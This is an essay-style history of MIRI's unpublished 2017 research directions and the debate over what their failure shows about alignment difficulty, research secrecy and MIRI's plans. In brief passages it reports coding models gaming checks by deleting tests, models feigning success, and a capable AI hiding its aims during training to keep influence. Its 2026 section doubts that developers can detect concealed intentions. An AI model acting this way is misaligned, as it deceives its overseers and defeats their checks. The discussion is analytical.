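Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky thought fairly well of much of the work Shimi had listed as promising. Yudkowsky had asked Bensinger to publicise a post by John Wentworth on the idea that neural networks naturally learn many of the same concepts as people. Shimi's list also included Hubinger, whom MIRI employed, and Stuart Armstrong, whose research MIRI was helping to pay for. As Bensinger understood it, Yudkowsky's complaint was that all the work in the field, including MIRI's, added up to far less than people would need to align the first AGI.

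Rohin Shah did not particularly agree with Shimi but could see how someone might honestly believe what Shimi had written. From outside MIRI, Shah saw public work on decision theory and logic, a machine-learning agenda it had dropped, and a private agenda about which he knew little more than that it "involved Haskell programmers".

Vaniver, a LessWrong user, suggested that the people who understand a problem best may end up the most pessimistic about it. Vaniver's example was a bridge to the Moon, which will fail however strong its metal is because the Moon moves relative to the Earth. Someone trying to build it can still develop stronger metals, build a taller tower with them, and feel that the work is going well. Vaniver thought that people who simply push forward from wherever they are have no way of noticing that the plan can't work. The comparison could apply equally well to MIRI's own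 project, since MIRI reported steady progress on it for two years before its leaders gave up.

Another reader considered whether Yudkowsky's pessimism might be a way of saving face, but thought there was too little evidence to conclude that. The reader observed that most people hold views that make their own work look useful, and that being wrong would also be inconvenient for optimists with connections in the AI industry. The reader gave MIRI credit for being able to change direction. Shimi also gave it some credit, but thought the change had taken far too long.

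Shimi later apologised for the comment, calling its tone needlessly aggressive and uncharitable. When Yudkowsky called most alignment research fake, Shimi had taken him to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending. He now thought Yudkowsky meant something closer to making a show of effort without really trying to solve the problem. Shimi was still not sure he agreed with that, but thought people could discuss it. He also said his attack on MIRI's choice of research was irrelevant to his point and withdrew it, though he still thought the choice was worth debating. A later commenter was sorry that Shimi had apologised, because they thought Yudkowsky often belittled people who disagreed with him and that Shimi had been right to be angry.

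The dates are evidence against the accusation that MIRI dismissed other people's work because its own had failed. In 2018, when it was hopeful about its own research, MIRI was already writing that systems resembling current ones would be too opaque to align. It also changed course in 2020, though not in the direction Shimi wanted.

### Whether failure should have changed MIRI's view of the alternatives

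MIRI had answered this sort of criticism in its December 2020 update, writing that losing confidence in its recent directions "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives".

This is consistent, because MIRI never assumed that one of the existing approaches to alignment must work. If it had, the failure of its own project would have raised the odds that another approach would succeed. MIRI had separate objections to the other approaches, chiefly that nobody could see what a trained network was aiming at, and the failure of its own project did not weaken them.

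The failure should still have made MIRI less confident in its judgement. Its leaders had expected their own research to go better than it did, and they relied on much the same intuitions about what sort of research works when they dismissed everyone else's. That part of Shimi's complaint still holds despite his apology. But the failure doesn't show whether MIRI was too harsh or too generous about other approaches, since a group that overrated its own favourite idea may have overrated the rest of the field as well.

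### Christiano's case against reading much into MIRI's record

Paul Christiano made a stronger argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. In June 2022 he replied to *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that no existing alignment plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. But he thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment was hard came largely from his own experience of working on it, and that this experience was a poor guide.

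Christiano doubted that MIRI's failure was good evidence that alignment is hard, for two reasons. Society had spent very little effort on alignment in total, and he thought MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If a group would also fail at ordinary research problems, its failure at alignment does not show that alignment is any harder than those problems. He concluded that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", and added that it might well be very hard.

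Christiano's example was corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI had failed to find a coherent formula for it, but he did not consider this much evidence that corrigibility was unworkable. Although he did not discuss the 2017 directions, his argument easily applies to them.

He also thought that Yudkowsky tended to move from the failure of a particular technique to pessimism about a whole line of research. A line of research is hopeless only if no version of it will work, including versions nobody has thought of yet, and a fault in one version doesn't show that. A commenter who had privately written a similar list of disagreements also complained that Yudkowsky slid from "this approach doesn't obviously solve the problem" to "this approach is doomed". MIRI's private project was one version of the search for an understandable alternative to gradient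 descent, and even Soares thought someone might rescue it.

Christiano warned that he was stating his disagreements mostly without argument, and the premise that most needs support is his low opinion of MIRI's research ability. "Logical Induction" counts against a sweeping version of that opinion, since a group with no talent for research would be unlikely to produce a paper that Aaronson considered major. But proving theorems about ideal reasoners is different from building a practical replacement for the most successful method in AI, and MIRI had no record of success at anything like the latter.

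Clara Collier made a similar criticism in 2025, in her Asterisk Magazine review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She wrote that modern AI was completely different from what Yudkowsky had imagined in 2008, yet "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". When a reader quoted the review under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser post, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the story had never depended on the type of AI. As Sabien understood it, Yudkowsky had always thought AGI would be very hard to align even if people built it from parts they thoroughly understood, and deep learning had made things worse because people did not understand its parts.

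If that is right, the 2017 project could have succeeded completely and still left much of the problem unsolved. MIRI would have had parts that people understood, but would still have had to build something safe out of them. The project's failure is therefore less discouraging than it would be if the only thing missing were an alternative to gradient descent.

### Other grounds for optimism

People who discount MIRI's record have to judge the difficulty of alignment in some other way. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, the last of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Shah gave three reasons for being more optimistic. The first was that many techniques don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. A system that only describes plans, for instance, can't cause a catastrophe unless its plans are too complicated for the people carrying them out to notice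 where they lead. Shah thought such techniques might keep working until AI was capable enough to end the period of danger. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that an AI's goals would turn out good enough without much work on alignment, and he expected some cooperation among developers to avoid the riskiest projects.

Yudkowsky replied that optimists stay optimistic by never describing anything concretely. When asked how powerful their safe AI will be, he said, they imagine it designing molecular machinery that could change the world, but when asked how safe it will be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof. Once they have to describe one system that is both powerful and safe, they find that a plan powerful enough to save the world contains far more instructions than a person could check. Neither man's argument here relied on the outcome of MIRI's research.

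Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, answered Yudkowsky's Bankless interview at length in 2023. He rejected the comparison with evolution that had shaped MIRI's distrust of trained systems. He argued that early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution could not directly reward them for caring about it. AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and their developers can reward them for acting on those values.

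Pope also thought that because neural networks had worked much better than Yudkowsky and many AI veterans expected, Yudkowsky had probably overestimated the difficulty of aligning them too. Yudkowsky had said in the interview that if he was wrong about alignment, his mistakes probably made the problem look easier than it was, because new engineering projects seldom turn out easier than people expect. Pope thought this was backwards, and that finding a mistake in an argument for extreme difficulty should usually make someone more hopeful.

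The forecasting argument is weaker than the one about evolution, because making a network capable and making it trustworthy are different tasks. A developer can see at once whether a network recognises cats, but not whether it has the right goals. Pope's argument about evolution addresses MIRI's reasoning directly. If it is correct, MIRI had less need for an alternative to gradient descent.

### The project as a long shot

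Sabien's comments on MIRI's past projects come closest to the view that the failure is weak evidence either way. He described the failed research push of 2020 and 2021 as a bet on "a speculative idea that had a shot at being amazing", though that push may have been a later effort than the 2017 project. He also thought MIRI's staff were fairly well calibrated when they put a percentage on a project's chances. The 2017 project was both large and vague, and he thought projects with either trait worked out less often than small, clear ones.

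MIRI warned its donors in 2017 that most experiments fail, which fits the view that the project was a long shot, but other statements fit it less well. One MIRI staff member later wrote that the institute would make an idea its main focus only if the idea had "a significant amount of hope, and not just a tiny scrap", and gave the 2017 directions as an example. In 2018, Soares thought it very possible that MIRI would clear up enough of the confusion in time. It is easier to call a project a long shot after it has failed, and MIRI never published the odds it had given this one.

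A project can also be a long shot because everyone involved shares the same mistaken assumption. When MIRI explained its turn to policy in January 2024, one reader objected that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them thought in similar ways. The reader compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but could not give up their traditional notions of space and time. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped those notions, and then it came quickly.

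The example is a good reason not to infer too much from a few related failures. But it comes from a problem that was eventually solved, and people remember unsolved problems less well. It is also little comfort to someone who thinks AGI is close, since physicists could be wrong about the ether for decades without serious harm.

### What the failure is worth in numbers

These views are easier to compare using Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Here, alignment is "hard" if nobody is likely to align AGI before someone builds it, and "tractable" otherwise. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider in 2017 thinks the two are equally likely, and gives MIRI's project a 95% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 70% chance if it is tractable.

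In 1,000 hypothetical worlds, alignment is hard in 500 and tractable in 500. The project fails in 475 of the hard worlds and 350 of the tractable ones, so alignment is hard in about 58% of the 825 failures. The outsider should therefore raise their probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 58%, which is a small change for three years' work by a large team.

Success would have been much more informative than failure, because failure was the expected result. The project succeeds in 25 of the hard worlds and 150 of the tractable ones, so success would have lowered the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to about 14%.

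The three views of the failure differ mainly in how likely MIRI was to fail even if alignment was tractable. If each person starts out 50% confident that alignment is hard, someone who thought MIRI had the best researchers and the right approach might put the chance of failing at a tractable problem at 20%, and should then move to 83%. Someone with Christiano's opinion of MIRI might say 97%, against 99% if alignment was hard, and would stay within a percentage point of 50%. Someone who considered the project a very long shot might say 90% against 95%, and would move only to 51%. The last two hardly change their minds about alignment, but the person who shares Christiano's opinion also has a reason to discount what MIRI's leaders say about everything else.

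This failure alone could raise someone's confidence that alignment is intractable from 50% to 95% only if a tractable alignment problem would have given MIRI a 95% chance of success. Nobody at MIRI claimed a chance anywhere near that high. Yudkowsky's near-certainty must have come mostly from other arguments, and people who already disagreed with him had little reason to change their minds. With the original figures, the failure would move someone from 90% to 92%, or from 10% to 13%.

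Many failures together could be stronger evidence than one. If ten separate projects had each had the same odds as in the original example, and all ten had failed, a person who started at 50% should reach about 95%. This is the best argument that MIRI's record is strong evidence, because it counts the work on corrigibility and human values along with the 2017 directions. But the calculation assumes that the projects failed independently. Much the same people chose MIRI's projects, using much the same ideas, so ten failures at MIRI are much weaker evidence than ten failures by unrelated groups.

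The answer also depends on why the project failed. Soares could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory. The table divides the 95% and the 70% among these causes. The figures are again invented and, for simplicity, based on the assumption that the failure had only one cause.

| Cause of failure | Chance if alignment is hard | Chance if alignment is tractable | Resulting chance that alignment is hard |
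|---|---|---|---|
| Poor execution | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Difficulty of the domain | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Flawed theory | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| Cause unknown | 95% | 70% | 58% |

A team can execute its ideas badly on any problem, so an outsider who learned that MIRI had done this should go back to 50%. Learning that the domain was too difficult should have the largest effect, because that is much more likely if alignment is hard. If the theory was flawed because MIRI had picked the wrong kind of algorithm, outsiders would learn almost nothing about alignment from the failure. If the flaw was that no method can be both as general as gradient descent and easy to understand, that would be bad news for anyone who was counting on such a method. The 55% is a compromise between these cases. Since MIRI kept the research private, outsiders cannot tell which row applies.

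Even the 67% may be too high, because MIRI was searching for an alternative to gradient descent. The difficulty of that search is closely tied to the difficulty of alignment only if people cannot align systems trained by gradient descent. For someone who thinks they can, MIRI's failure resembles a failed attempt to replace the petrol engine, which would be very weak evidence of how hard it is to make cars safe.

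### Whether trained systems are too opaque, as of 2026

MIRI's premise about trained systems is still in dispute. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers only have to cope with the small step from each model to the next, not make the methods they used on GPT-3 work on a far more capable model. One commenter pointed out that coding models now cheat less often by deleting the tests their programs have to pass, so training evidently can change what models aim at. Others answered that nobody knows what goals current models have or can reliably choose them, and that models still often try to look successful rather than succeed. One of them read Anthropic's safety reports as showing that the grounds for trusting its models were getting weaker. The company's checks rely partly on the models being unable to hide bad intentions, which becomes less safe to assume as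 they improve. So developers can influence trained systems more than MIRI's premise might suggest, but they still can't inspect a model's goals and confirm that they are right, as MIRI thought alignment would require.

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward. He also agreed that a capable enough AI could have any of a wide range of aims and still score well in training, because scoring well would help it keep its influence over the world, so good results in training would reveal little about its goals. But he thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, and mostly ignorant of the state of that field. Christiano accepted that the problem seemed hard and that many people were too optimistic about it.

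## Whether outsiders can judge research that was never published

Much of the disagreement about the 2017 project depends on facts that only MIRI has. Outsiders have to rely on Soares's short statement, the hints in MIRI's earlier posts, and the recollections of people who worked there.

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, complained that in some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or how it had turned out. Yudkowsky had linked to some papers on corrigibility that he considered failures. But as far as the writer knew, neither he nor MIRI had published a detailed post-mortem of its approaches. MIRI's staff did write about their broader mistakes in running research, but readers could not check those accounts against the work. The writer expected readers either to repeat the mistakes or to trust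 MIRI blindly.

The writer also thought that people with odd ideas might keep quiet because they imagined that MIRI had already tried something similar, failed, and told nobody. One deliberately silly example was a team in which each member plays one region of the brain. The writer conceded that this probably wouldn't work, but outsiders couldn't know whether MIRI had secretly tried it. Without a published list of dead ends, people don't know what to skip and may pass over ideas that nobody has tried.

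The risk that another group will exactly repeat MIRI's work on its 2017 research directions is probably small, since few others were looking for a replacement for gradient descent. The lack of an explanation for why the work failed is a greater loss than any repeated effort.

### Secrecy and working alone

Readers of Yudkowsky's "incredibly grim" 2021 discussion argued about secrecy. One commenter could see why someone would hide a breakthrough in AI capability, but not why an alignment researcher would be working on one. The commenter's possible explanation was that neural networks may be too opaque, so researchers look for other building blocks, and those might turn out to make AI more powerful. This describes MIRI's 2017 project well.

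The commenter objected that nobody knew how to align an AI even with unlimited computing power, a case in which the choice of building blocks hardly matters. Researchers could work on that problem first, and in public, where more people could help and AI developers would be more likely to use the results. Similar reasoning was behind MIRI's Agent Foundations research, most of which MIRI had published.

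Another reader replied that work on alignment and work on capability are hard to separate. For example, if developers train an AI to predict which plans people will approve of, any general improvement in prediction will help with this. The first commenter answered that if the two were inseparable, secrecy would be useless, because either an AI powerful enough to transform the world would also be aligned enough, or it wouldn't be and nobody could do anything about it. The commenter thought secrecy made sense only "if you're going to solve alignment and capability all by yourself", and was extremely sceptical of that plan.

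That conclusion is too strong, because research can help with both alignment and capability but help one much more than the other. The commenter accepted this and proposed publishing work that helps alignment enough relative to how much it helps capability. The commenter thought that work that fails this test is usually not worth doing at all. But researchers can apply the test in advance only if they know roughly what their ideas will lead to, and Soares had argued in 2018 that they often don't.

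A different worry was that companies might mistake a partial solution for a complete one. For example, a developer might adopt a reliable way to specify the right goals and go ahead with a dangerous system, even though the method does nothing about an AI that only pretends to share those goals. The first commenter replied that researchers can describe the flaws when they publish, and that many developers would go ahead anyway. A group that hides its partial results is betting that it can find a complete solution without outside criticism. The commenter could imagine this working for something like the Manhattan Project, but no AI safety organisation was close to that.

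Whether a group should keep its research closed depends largely on what it is trying to do. A commenter on Bensinger's 2018 post thought that keeping research closed by default was a very bad way to build a field, but made sense for an institute wholly focused on its own research for the next few years. By the end of 2020, those years had passed and MIRI had lost confidence in the research.

### Whether failure weakens the case for secrecy

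MIRI had given several reasons for secrecy, and the failure most weakens its hope that secrecy would speed up the research. The work went too slowly in private, though nobody can show that it would have gone faster in the open.

MIRI had also said that half-formed ideas were of little use to other people. In 2018 this was a reason to wait until the ideas were clearer. Once MIRI had moved most of its effort elsewhere, a clearer version might never come, so outsiders had less to gain from waiting. They could also now learn why an approach had stopped working, and a few pages on that could save another researcher a year.

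The fear that publishing would speed up AI is harder to dismiss, because an idea can fail to make AI understandable and still make it more capable. The failure is some evidence that these ideas wouldn't do so, since the people who knew them best announced no practical results from them. Soares had also conceded that the danger shrinks as AGI gets closer, and developers have since made very fast progress without MIRI's help. The risk of publishing is therefore probably lower than it was in 2018, but MIRI couldn't take the ideas back if it turned out to be wrong.

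Another defence of the policy is that researchers need secrecy rules in place early, because by the time they know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start keeping secrets. This is a good argument for secrecy while a project is running, whether or not the project succeeds. It is much weaker afterwards, when the researchers can review their results and decide which are harmless.

Without releasing the ideas, MIRI could have said which properties it wanted the new foundations to have, how far it got, and what obstacles it met. It could also have shown the work to a few outsiders. In the 2021 discussion, a reader who worried about publishing too freely suggested sharing some results with 5 or 20 people at first, and the writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a large private conference every year. MIRI may have done something like this quietly, but a private review doesn't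 help the public unless the reviewers report what they concluded.

### Taylor's account from inside MIRI

Secrecy also affected people who worked at MIRI. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described her time in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking.) She recalled that belief in short timelines spread among the leaders of both organisations in 2017 and that MIRI became very secretive about its research. She "learned almost nothing" about the secret projects many of her colleagues were working on.

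According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also said that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion could make it come sooner.

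If Taylor's memory is right, MIRI lost some internal criticism as well as the outside criticism it had expected to lose. The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the ideal research group would be "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and MIRI's private retreats had followed the same idea. Taylor describes barriers between colleagues in the same office. But she left in 2017, when the new directions were just starting, so her account doesn't show how MIRI ran the project later.

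Two months later, Taylor published a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. She argued that MIRI's rules hid the information people needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. Outsiders have the same problem, since they can't tell whether MIRI is withholding a dangerous idea or work that would interest almost no one.

She also recalled an exchange implying that MIRI already knew of a working design for AGI and that she could come up with one herself at short notice just by thinking about it. She called this sort of thing "ridiculous". Nothing MIRI has published suggests that it had such a design.

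Soares replied to Taylor's first post that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had written that he often talked about needing a plan to save the world, which might involve using a limited AI to design technology to copy a human mind onto a computer. Soares said that when he talked about what "we" should do, he meant humanity, not MIRI, and that he had no great confidence in that plan. The examples he gave did not concern the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

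Much of the argument that followed was about Taylor's health. She had suffered a psychotic episode in October 2017 and considered MIRI's secrecy one of several causes. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander attributed it more to a social circle outside MIRI, which Taylor disputed in her follow-up. Their disagreement is relevant to how an institute should treat its staff, but not to the quality of the research.

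Others defended the secrecy. One commenter pointed out that interns and operations staff don't need to know the details of technical research, and that an intelligence agency would try to hack MIRI if it believed the institute was a year or two from AGI. The risk of hacking is a good reason for strict rules at a group that close to AGI, but a weaker one at a group doing what Soares called "blue sky" research.

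Taylor did not believe that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, though she acknowledged that she might be disillusioned. She had worked on the public research, including logical induction, so she was well placed to judge it. Her opinion of the private research counts for much less, because she said she knew almost nothing about it.

### What donors had to go on

Taylor compared the position of MIRI's supporters to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a sound used car is worth $10,000, a faulty one is worth $2,000, and half the cars are faulty. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $6,000. The owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, so most of the cars left on the market are faulty and buyers offer even less.

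Donors have reason to discount research they can't inspect, because charities with good results usually have a reason to publish them. MIRI had an explanation for not publishing other than poor results, but donors could not check whether its results were good.

Some donors stopped giving to MIRI. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compared AI safety charities every year on the Effective Altruism Forum, had donated for years but declined to in 2018 because of MIRI's lack of disclosure. A researcher whom MIRI funded, and who published most of the resulting work, thought it "fair enough" to judge alignment organisations only by their public output. By that standard, MIRI's 2017 research directions count for almost nothing. The standard makes sense for someone choosing between charities, but it can't show that the unpublished work was worthless.

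Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017, citing among its reasons a very positive review of logical induction by an outside machine-learning researcher. That work was in a paper anyone could read. For its 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy said that it saw the arguments for and against much as before, and it let the combined judgement of a committee settle the amount. The 2019 grant shows that people still trusted MIRI, but this is much weaker evidence of the private research's quality than an outside review would have been.

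### What the research was for

Even the purpose of the private research is in dispute. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) reopened an argument with Yudkowsky that went back to 2004. Dai mainly criticized MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a "Friendly AI" (MIRI's early name for an aligned AI) powerful enough to change the world. MIRI had dropped that plan mostly because alignment proved technically hard, but Dai thought the plan was bad even if alignment was easy.

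One of Dai's reasons was that a small team could never be sure it had found every hidden safety problem, so the plan was pointless if the team was too careful to ever switch its AI on, and reckless if it switched the AI on anyway. Dai also objected that MIRI was relying on its own controversial philosophy, that success would give a small group enormous power, that most of the world would not have trusted MIRI with it, and that the plan encouraged companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

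Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answered that the case for the plan had always been that the alternatives were even worse. He argued that someone was going to build such an AI eventually, and that a large international project would run into most of the same problems. He also doubted that MIRI's plan had done much to speed up the race, and guessed that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful.

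Dai's post originally said that MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, and for most of that time he thought their plan was to make technical progress on alignment, build a public field around it, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He understood much less about the four or five years of confidential research, when he thought MIRI might have been trying to build an aligned AI.

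Taylor remembered discussions at MIRI about what a limited AI could do to end the danger, such as destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, people told her it had to be something much bigger. But she did not claim that MIRI meant to build the AI itself, and said that confidentiality made it hard to know how much influence MIRI thought it had. Habryka replied that advising whoever builds AGI on how to use it is very different from planning to build it. He couldn't rule out that MIRI had such a plan, but thought it fairly unlikely. Dai changed the wording to "world-altering", and suggested that intentions at MIRI had varied and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved in building something.

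Some older evidence supports Dai's view. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us." For the period after 2017, MIRI's documents fit Habryka's view better. Its 2017 strategy involved steering the field towards kinds of AI that developers could understand, and its stated goal in 2018 was deconfusion. MIRI most likely wanted to find foundations on which it or someone else could later build a limited AGI.

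Habryka also tentatively suggested that MIRI had tried confidential research, "possibly in an attempt to maybe just build an aligned AI system", realised that this wouldn't work, and changed course. He thought this was roughly what Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire", meaning to abandon a design that can't be shown to be safe. About fourteen years earlier, Carl Shulman, then a researcher at MIRI, had predicted that a careful team would be able to do this.

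MIRI deserves some credit for stopping, but its case only loosely resembles the one Shulman had in mind, a team that gives up a design because it might be dangerous. Soares and Yudkowsky moved on because they had lost hope that the research would succeed. They never said they had a design worth worrying about, and MIRI did not stop the work completely.

### How much was lost

How much the world lost in 2020 depends partly on whether MIRI was relying on a leading developer to adopt its methods or planned to build AGI itself before anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research had a 20% chance of succeeding, and that AGI built on its results had a 50% chance of a good outcome. If there was a 25% chance that a leading developer would adopt the methods, the whole plan had a 2.5% chance of working. If MIRI had to build AGI first, an institute with about 20 researchers might have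 had a 2% chance of managing it, which would give the plan a 0.2% chance of working. The failure was therefore a smaller loss to everyone else if MIRI planned to build AGI itself, even though it would have been a bigger blow to MIRI's own hopes.

Dai would put the second figure even lower, or below zero. Dai thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark", since MIRI might well have destroyed the world if they had almost worked. One participant replied that a team could try to solve alignment and build nothing unless it succeeded. Dai answered that cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, and years later someone found that the proof rested on a false assumption, even though the whole research community was checking their work. A small, secretive team would not have that many people checking its work.

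If MIRI was mainly trying to understand the problem, its research may not have failed completely, because a partial understanding can be more useful than an unfinished system. Soares's solution to the original tiling agents problem was one useful result, and there may be others. But secrecy would also do the most harm in this case, because insights that MIRI no longer plans to build on are useful only if other people learn about them.

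MIRI does not appear to have released the technical content of the 2017 directions since then. In 2022 it published a 2017 draft by Yudkowsky, but the draft was about how to run an AGI project responsibly, not about new foundations for optimisation. In the 2025 debate, people who had spent years at or around MIRI were still trying to work out from memory what it had been doing.
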